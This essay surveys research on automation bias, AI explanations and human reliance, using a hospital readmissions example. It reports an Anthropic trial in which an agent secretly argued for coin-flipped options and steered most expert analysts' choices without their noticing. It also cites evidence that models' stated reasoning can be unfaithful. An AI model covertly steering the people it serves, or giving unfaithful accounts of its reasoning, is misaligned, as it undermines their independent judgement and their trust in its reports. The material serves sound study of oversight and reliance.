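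Wu and colleagues propose using a language model to suggest graphs to try, then choosing between them on the data alone. In their experiments, this found better graphs than traditional methods or methods that used the model's causal claims. But it doesn't help with a confounder that nobody recorded, because nobody can score a graph on a variable that isn't in the data, so the hospital would still need somebody's judgement about the nurses.

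The evidence against asking a language model for the size of an effect is clearer. Yamaoka and colleagues gave four models correct causal graphs from seven real studies, with no data, and asked for the strength of each arrow. The three larger models gave different answers on repeated runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. On one graph, GPT-5.4's estimates were closer to the truth by one measure after the researchers added a false arrow. The researchers advise against using such estimates in real clinical decisions. Newer models may do better, but a front end with access to the hospital's records doesn't need a language model to guess effect sizes from memory.

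Suggesting possible confounders is much safer. If the front end wrongly suggests that the nurses tended to phone healthier patients, the manager loses only the time it takes to check with the ward. But when the figure of 6.4 points rests on an unstated assumption that they didn't, the manager has no reason to check.

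## Why people stop checking automated answers

The hospital manager could ask one of the nurses how they chose whom to phone. Whether the manager asks depends partly on habit. Psychologists had studied that habit for decades before chatbots existed, mostly in pilots and industrial plant operators, who monitor machines that are usually right.

### What happens to a supervisor's skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where a computer runs the process and a person takes over if something goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while a beginner overshoots. This skill fades without practice, so someone who has spent years watching a screen may be no better than a beginner. Yet the operator has to take over just when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too,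 because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check each decision, only whether the results look acceptable.

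The hospital manager is in much the same position, able to judge whether a drop of 6.4 points sounds plausible but not whether the analysis behind it was sound. Loss of skill is a greater risk for the hospital's analysts. If a front end takes over their routine comparisons, they get less practice at spotting problems the manager would need them to catch. Bainbridge argues from earlier studies, though, and most of her examples involve physical control under time pressure. She also notes that people who aren't rushed can be impressive problem solvers, and a manager often has days to decide.

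### Missed events and false instructions

The classic experiment on automation bias is by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). As Skitka describes it in *Automation*, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target in a simple flight simulation while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

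There were 100 events. The aid announced 88 correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a false instruction on six. Missing an event because the aid is silent is an error of omission. Following a false instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, is an error of commission. These are the average numbers of events that students handled correctly, some of them worked out from the reported errors and totals:

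| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a false instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. They also followed 65% of its false instructions. But they did better overall, because the aid helped with ordinary events, which were the majority. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful once it was wrong about one event in five. That calculation assumes all errors are equally serious, which they rarely are. A hospital could benefit from a front end that gets a hundred routine counts right, and still lose more than it gained if one wrong answer led it to fund a useless programme.

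On average, the students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below its actual 94%. Their errors were more closely related to how they saw their own role than to how reliable they thought the aid was. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone wouldn't be enough to diagnose a fire. A manager who can explain why correlation isn't causation may likewise fail to apply that idea to the answer on the screen.

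Skitka also tested some remedies on 144 other students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students that they must verify the instructions had no significant effect either. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them followed 2.6 of the six false instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. A standard line under each answer asking users to check important information resembles the "Verify" prompt, so it may do little.

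### Attention, trust and how much the machine does

Competing demands on attention explain this better than laziness does. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People look where they think they are needed, and a machine that usually works seems to need the least attention. This is a sensible way to divide attention until the machine fails. Experts do it too, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. A manager with twenty decisions to make before lunch probably won't check the front end's answer carefully, though the same manager might with only one question and more time.

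Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that people's trust in a system should match what it can do. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so a busy person may rely on a system without trusting it much. People who trust a system too much use it where it fails, while too little trust leads them to ignore it where it works. Trust should also match each kind of answer a system gives. If a front end is excellent at counting patients and poor at estimating causes, a manager who trusts all its answers equally will trust the causal ones too much. Lee and See say people can base trust on a system's past performance, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do, but a front end's users often know little about the first two.

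More automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, according to NASA slides on the subject. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse with failures. The harm was most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began to select actions.

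A front end can cross that line, from reporting an estimate to recommending an action, within a paragraph. A manager who reads "The difference is 6.4 points, with an interval from 3.3 to 9.5" still has to decide what to do, while "expand the phone programme" already recommends a decision. The 18 experiments did not involve written statistical answers, so the exact boundary may differ for these, but the result is a reason to test recommendations separately from estimates.

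### Why a written answer is harder to check than a cockpit

The students in the flight simulation could check the aid at a glance against perfectly accurate gauges beside it. The hospital manager has no such gauge for the effect of phone calls, so checking the estimate would require someone to examine the code, ask how the nurses chose their patients, or run an experiment. Automation bias in the laboratory was a failure to look at evidence already on the screen, so managers could well accept wrong answers more often than the students did.

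Feedback on a causal estimate is also slower, if it comes at all. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may find out within minutes. If the hospital expands its phone programme and readmissions fall the next year, the cause could be a mild winter or a new discharge policy. If they rise, they might have risen further without the calls. Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so a false estimate may never be noticed, and the front end would keep its good reputation. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late to fix. A wrong causal estimate is hard to notice because it looks the same as a right one.

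Prose may add to the problem because it is easy to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the readable ones true slightly more often. The experiment tested the legibility of short statements, so it is only indirect evidence about well-written reports. In the experiments on the calibration gap, length had a similar effect on readers' confidence. Bainbridge also wondered how much operators would learn from a display that presented information so well that they could take it in without thinking.

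Prose also doesn't show which parts the software calculated and which it added when writing the sentence. In the simulator, the aid's messages and the gauges were in different parts of the screen. But "calls cut readmissions by 6.4 percentage points" puts a calculated number together with a causal verb, "cut", so a manager who finds the subtraction correct may take this as support for the whole sentence.

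### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the records can't answer the question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say they don't know when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

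In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Some requests to the AI had failed, so the team repeated the experiment with prerecorded wrong answers. The rates were then 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether participants' pay depended on accuracy. When it did, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

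| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, experiment 3 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Declined, experiment 4 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined, experiment 5 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, experiment 3 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Correct, experiment 4 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Correct, experiment 5 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the third experiment, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, even though those with AI were right about a third as often. The AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have displaced some right answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge.

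Paying participants for accuracy led them to ask for advice less often (on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment) and to get more answers right. Payment had little effect on how often they declined to answer in that experiment, but a clearer effect in the fourth, where every question came with a reminder of the stakes. Even so, the paid group with AI in the third experiment got 17% right and about 81% wrong, losing roughly 6 cents a question, when they would have lost nothing by declining every time. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier work by Skitka's team, in which holding people accountable for accuracy also reduced automation bias. A hospital might therefore get more careful checking by making the manager answerable for the result, though a penalty of a few cents is a poor guide to how people behave when their job is at stake.

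The participants didn't know the advice was wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they argue that its errors rule out sensible delegation. People who have found chatbots reliable have some reason to prefer a chatbot's answer to no answer, and stronger models such as GPT-5.5 got most of the same questions right. Nobody has tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually correct. The experiments also used film trivia, such as a claim about a football shirt, which gave participants nothing to inspect. A manager reading the output of a statistical model can inspect a sample size or ask about a comparison group. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that fluent wording lowers people's threshold for answering, but they did not vary the wording, so trust in AI or a wish to save effort could explain the results equally well.

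### How often people question a chatbot

Outside the laboratory, people question chatbots more than these results might suggest. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of real conversations. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it. Users asked the chatbot to support its answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases, and went on without doing either in the rest.

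This figure is hard to compare with the laboratory results. It leaves out users who stopped replying, and it counts users as accepting an answer if they carried on after looking it up elsewhere. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the reply comes from the same system. The study also doesn't measure which answers were wrong, so it can't show whether those were the ones users questioned. A language model sorted the replies. One human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "checking" and "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

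Questioning also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help, 12.4% of those that began by seeking information and 5.2% of those about writing. One possible reason is feedback, since users can see at once that an answer is bad when its code doesn't run. If so, questions about causes might get less scrutiny than average, though Biswas and Lin did not test this.

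The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. In a small check, the software that detected these appeals was right about two-thirds of the time, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved records may also omit links that users saw on screen. Users were only slightly more likely to ask for supporting evidence when an answer expressed uncertainty.

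### Rejecting good advice

People can also rely on machines too little. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Frequent false alarms can cause disuse. In the flight simulation, a student who ignored the aid completely would have handled about five fewer events in every hundred.

In one task in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people used applications to predict how well business students would do, and could tie a bonus to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecasters. They seemed to forgive human errors more readily than the model's. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same team found that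 people chose a model more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports an apparently opposite result. People moved their estimates further towards the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. National security experts gave the advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate. The two sets of findings are fairly compatible, because participants in the 2019 study had not seen the algorithm make mistakes.

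People turn away from automated answers because of errors they can see, which may not be the errors that matter. A manager who notices that a front end has put a ward in the wrong building might stop using it even for counts it gets right. But the manager could go on trusting a front end that reports confounded estimates as effects, because nothing shows them the mistake.

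## Do prose explanations help people catch a model's errors?

A hospital manager who is told only that calls cut readmissions by 6.4 points can accept the figure or ignore it. If the front end also gives reasons, the manager might spot a bad one and reject the figure. Natural-language explanations are prose accounts of why a model gave a particular output. The main hope for them is that people who see the reasons will be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

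To test this, researchers give some people a model's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. They use questions with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong, and measure accuracy, agreement (how often people accept the model's right answers) and error recovery (how often people replace its wrong answers with right ones). The three are linked:

accuracy = (share the model gets right × agreement) + (share it gets wrong × error recovery)

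If a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy, even if they never catch an error. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out that earlier studies in which explanations raised accuracy had this problem. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from a model that gave explanations, but the model alone would have been right 87% of the time.

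### More acceptance without more accuracy

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the model and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks. In two, people judged whether a beer or book review was positive, and the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. In the third, people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the explanations were one or two sentences that a researcher had adapted from a preparation book.

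People in the comparison group saw the model's confidence as well as its answer, which made the group harder to beat than one shown the answer alone. They outperformed both the model and unaided people in all three tasks, and explanations brought no significant further gain in any of them. In the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the model's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. In the book review task, however, the highlights helped people when the model was wrong. The LSAT task was also a harsh test because the model's mistakes came with carefully written arguments. The preparation book didn't defend wrong options, so the researcher wrote a supporting argument for each.

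Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested prose explanations written by a language model. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw nothing else, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

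Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Only neutral wording significantly increased how often people followed the prediction. The increase for mild persuasion fell just short of significance, and extreme persuasion had less effect. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Lukassen and colleagues' energy-forecasting experiments had a similar result for corrupted inputs, but with language models as the readers.

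### Opposite results for puzzles and verbal logic

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. The first two used visual puzzles, in which students work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first, 27 students gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation in prose or as a heatmap, and could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and did not improve after the explanation (48.8%). Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

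The second experiment had 100 students and the third, on LSAT questions, had 80. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. These are the results for the main groups of 20:

| | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer with AI prose | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
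| LSAT, answer with AI prose | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, answer with expert prose | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, students who read prose recovered from 13 of 80 wrong answers, compared with 30 of 80 for students who saw a probability for each option. The differences in recovery between the AI-assisted groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of prose, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with prose, a specialised puzzle-solving network supplied those with probabilities, and the team selected the puzzles separately for each group.

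On the LSAT questions, adding GPT-5's prose explanation to its answer raised students' accuracy by 24 points. By the formula above, 16 of those points came from students accepting more right answers, and 8 from better error recovery. Students still corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant. It's hard to be sure that the gain in recovery was too, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, probably through a copying error.

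### Understanding a model without agreeing with it

Explanations can succeed at something other than helping people catch errors. In *Tell Me a Story!*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 turn SHAP attributions (each input's contribution to a prediction) into short narratives. In one of their surveys, 68 people acted as bank employees and answered questions about a model's loan decisions, sometimes from a narrative and sometimes from a SHAP chart.

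| | Narrative | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predicted the effect of changing two inputs | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Matched a statement to the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Made the same loan decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. This benefits someone who wants to know what drives a risk score, and it came without any increase in agreement with the model. But the loan question had no right answer, so the survey can't show whether narratives helped people recognise bad decisions. A person can understand that a model refused a loan because the applicant was unemployed and still not know whether the applicant would have repaid it.

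### Can readers check the steps?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that the results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. For example, if an AI reports that a maze has a way out, a reader who sees the route can trace it and look for walls. A list of the factors that influenced a prediction about reoffending gives the reader no comparable way to check the prediction.

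Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In all five that did, people with AI help outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld decided what counted as checkable after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

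Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea more directly. In their first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was wrong one time in five. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The highlighting made no difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and also fell when people earned more for a right answer. So for an explanation to reduce overreliance, checking it has to be much less work than solving the problem.

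This would explain why written working didn't help the students in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026). The 19 students judged whether answers to competition maths problems were right, and their judgements were correct 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. They could already do most of the problems, so they had little to gain. Zhu and colleagues also found that stronger models' wrong answers were harder to spot. That would make errors in today's systems harder to catch, but the raters in that part of the study were language models.

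People can be very good at finding an error when it is visible in the explanation they are reading. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to maths, logic and factual questions and showed them to 50 people. When the solutions were in plain step-by-step prose, people picked out the wrong step 95.5% of the time. When the solutions were laid out as a plan followed by its execution, they did so 57.1% of the time and raised more false alarms on correct solutions. Yet slightly more people preferred the planned format, so a company that chose its format by asking users could end up with a worse one. The percentages are rough because each is based on fewer than 50 judgments.

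Links to sources also help readers check a model's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people shown sources relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones.

Cohen and colleagues' results fit the checkability account only partly, because LSAT questions and visual puzzles are both entirely on the page. Effort may make the difference. A student can compare an explanation with the words of an LSAT argument line by line, but has to turn a sentence about rotating shapes back into a picture before checking it. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, though their experiments also differed in the models and the style of explanation.

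Bansal and colleagues' LSAT result is harder to explain. Participants could see the argument and a short written explanation, but gained nothing over seeing the model's confidence. One reason may be that they rarely tried to check the answer. In a sample of their comments, only 2% mentioned using explanations to validate the model's answer, compared with 17% in the review tasks. The quality of the prose also seems to matter. Cohen and colleagues reused Bansal's expert explanations and found that students did much better with explanations from GPT-5.

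GPT-5's explanations had another advantage, which is that they covered all four options. The puzzle prose gave reasons only for the AI's choice. Seeing the case for each option might help people catch errors even when they can't verify every step. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, provide some support for this. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong, and asked whether each answer was right:

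| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| With reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| With reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| With the model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw reasons on both sides. But each group had only 25 people, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. Bansal and colleagues had also tried explaining the model's top two LSAT options, and found no significant benefit over explaining one.

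Palod and colleagues found that reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but did not raise acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. If the result holds up, it is also a problem for the checkability account, because most of these readers couldn't solve the problems and probably couldn't fully check the reasoning. The account is still the best available guide to when prose will help, but it leaves out the quality of the explanation and whether the reader bothers to check it.

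### What the hospital manager can check

Participants in Marusich and colleagues' study could see from the table that a student had missed two classes, but not whether students who miss two classes usually pass, because that evidence was in other students' records. Even with those records, they couldn't have been sure whether a particular student would pass. Fok and Weld illustrate this uncertainty with two loan applicants who have identical details, one of whom defaults while the other repays.

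Prose explanations usually give people little help in checking claims about uncertainty and confounding. Suppose the front end explains its 6.4-point figure by writing that nurses catch medication problems early, that the analysis adjusted for age and diagnosis, and that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The manager can check the subtraction. To check the claim about chance, the manager would need the group sizes and a formula that few managers would use. The part about medication problems may sound sensible, but nothing in the explanation shows how the nurses chose whom to phone.

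A front end can show the manager some of the evidence. For example, a manager who saw the readmissions split by risk grade could quickly tell that the 6.4 points are suspect. But this works only for factors the hospital recorded.

### Explanations that don't match what the model did

An explanation is unfaithful if it doesn't describe how the model produced its output. Martens and colleagues print a narrative about a refused loan in which the applicant lives in "their own house", although the table beside it lists the housing as rented. A reader with the table can catch that mistake. Five of the data scientists they surveyed also complained that the narratives contained assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and such assumptions are harder to catch.

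Readers seem to be poor judges of whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer. Participants in a study by Palod and colleagues said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written these explanations afterwards. They said the same of only 56.5% of the reasoning texts that the answering model had produced before giving its answer. Even those texts may not be a true record. Palod and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, as evidence that models' answers don't always follow from their written reasoning.

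Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the reader can check the answer. This is true of a logic problem, where a valid argument proves the answer however the model found it, but not of a statistical result. "The analysis adjusted for diagnosis" is a claim about what the code did, and if the code didn't adjust for diagnosis, the 6.4 points mean something different. Such misleading claims were rare among the newer models that Zhang and Coston tested, but a manager who sees only the prose can't tell which responses contain them.

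## When experts analyse data through an AI agent

A hospital manager who can't check the front end's work could pass the question to an analyst. The analyst would probably use an AI agent too, so passing it on is safer only if training in statistics makes people less likely to accept whatever the agent proposes.

*Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 people who practise causal inference worked with Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. They had to evaluate a voluntary advisory service for the members of a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it or stop it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) that about 40% of the farms had enrolled, and that the board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4% but did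 not define productivity.

### Five decisions with two defensible options

The analysts had to make four analytic choices and a final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options from the study's own diagram:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for differences in levels |
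| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Each analytic choice could move the estimate by several points, enough to change whether it meets the board's threshold. Suppose the advice raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 4%. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1%, so the programme passes on one measure and fails on the other. Weighting can matter as much. If a farm producing 900 tonnes gains 1% and a farm producing 100 tonnes gains 9%, the average gain per farm is 5%, but weighted by production it is 1.8%.

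Adjusting for levels gives a biased estimate if the enrolled farms were already better run in ways nobody recorded, while difference-in-differences does so if they were already improving faster than the others.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for its option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

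### How often the analysts followed

On the four analytic choices, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four measures, and the lean had a clear effect on two of them:

| Measure | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts picked on the four analytic choices | 72 points | below 0.001 |
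| Whether analysts abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Which final recommendation they made | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether their recommendation conflicted with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The 86% and the 72 points express the same result in two ways. If nobody deliberately went against the agent, 72% of the choices depended on the coin toss, and the other 28% would have been the same either way. Half of that 28% matched the agent by chance, which brings the total to 86%. The agent therefore determined most of the analysts' choices, but fewer than the 86% that matched it.

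The direct effect on the recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, although a study of only 50 people could easily miss a real effect of 17 points. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, its leans on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% figure is uncertain because the difference is about ten people at most, and four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, with roughly three analysts for each. Indirect influence is still plausible because the choices determined the estimate and the board had said what estimate it needed.

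KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time, but there can't have been more than a few dozen such cases.

The analysts showed no suspicion that anyone had set the agent's preferences, and those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendations as the others. The researchers filed their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This flaw doesn't matter much because the effect, at 72 points, is so large.

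### Influence is not the same as error

Studies of overreliance count how often people accept wrong answers. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this approach requires a right answer, and their trial had none. An analyst who chose yield per hectare because the agent recommended it, for example, made a reasonable choice. The trial therefore shows that the agent influenced expert judgment, but not that it made the analyses less accurate.

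The choice of which farms the estimate should cover seems less open than the others. A board deciding whether to extend a service to every farm needs to know what it would do for farms that haven't joined, so an estimate for enrolled farms alone doesn't quite answer the question. The argument for that estimate is that the data are much more informative about enrolled farms. But if the full membership was the better target, some of the analysts who followed the agent made a mistake.

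It is also unclear how far the agent misled the analysts about their own reasoning. They recalled most of their decisions accurately. Yet when they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These findings don't prove that the experts were fooled, although news reports said they did. Someone convinced by a good argument would normally repeat it when asked to justify a choice, without naming whoever suggested it.

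The figures are more worrying for anyone who reads the analyst's report. A hospital board would take a well-argued case for one outcome measure as a sign that the analyst had weighed the alternatives. Turner, a data scientist, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

A human colleague who spoke first and argued for one option might have been just as influential, since people tend to stay close to the first suggestion they hear. The trial had no such colleague for comparison. Its agent was also instructed to take sides, and an ordinary agent might argue less. But an ordinary agent might simply write the code for its preferred option, leaving the analyst with even less reason to notice that there was a choice.

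### Flaws with and without the agent

The trial's most favourable result for the agent was a lower rate of serious errors. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese technology report, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

This comparison was not randomised, since 11 of the 61 analysts recruited chose not to use the agent. The percentages correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 without the agent and three out of 50 with it. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups may have differed in skill, effort or familiarity with current tools. Anthropic's commercial interest is also a bigger concern here than for the main result, which is not favourable to its product.

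Other research makes it plausible that AI agents really do help with coding. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* reports on six models that each attempted 40 statistical programming tasks. They succeeded 84% of the time when they could only write code, and 97% when they could also run and revise it. Most of the gain came from letting the models revise their scripts.

People can still delegate too much to an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience of data science used the same agent on a company's hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid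 solutions may have been more common because weaker analysts delegated more.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also found that expertise was associated with success, in a much larger dataset of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Novices achieved verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better. A language model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could exaggerate the link. Success counted as verified if there was evidence such as passing tests, but an analysis could pass every test even if nobody had examined the choice of outcome variable.

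Training therefore seems to help people get working code and valid methods, but seems to do less to stop an agent from choosing between valid methods for them. IT之家 reports that in the Anthropic trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people. With 50 people, the trial could have detected only a large difference. The analysts were also less senior than some headlines implied. All had passed a test of causal inference, but almost a third had two years' experience or less.

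They were new to farming as well, and a hospital's own analyst might have firmer views about how to measure readmissions. But knowing the field doesn't guarantee independent judgement. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the listing prices of homes. The prices swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience as much as they swayed students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

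### What analysts look at when they check

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave 22 professional analysts finished AI analyses to check, rather than asking them to work with an agent as the trial did. Each analysis came with a prose explanation, commented code, summary charts, and data tables, including those from intermediate steps, that the analysts could search, sort and filter. They could not ask the AI follow-up questions.

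Most experts began by working out what the AI had done. They used the prose and code to get an overview of the steps and confirm the details, and the tables as a supporting check. When something looked wrong, they checked whether the values in the data made sense, then used the prose and code to trace the problem. Each format was useful, mostly in combination with another.

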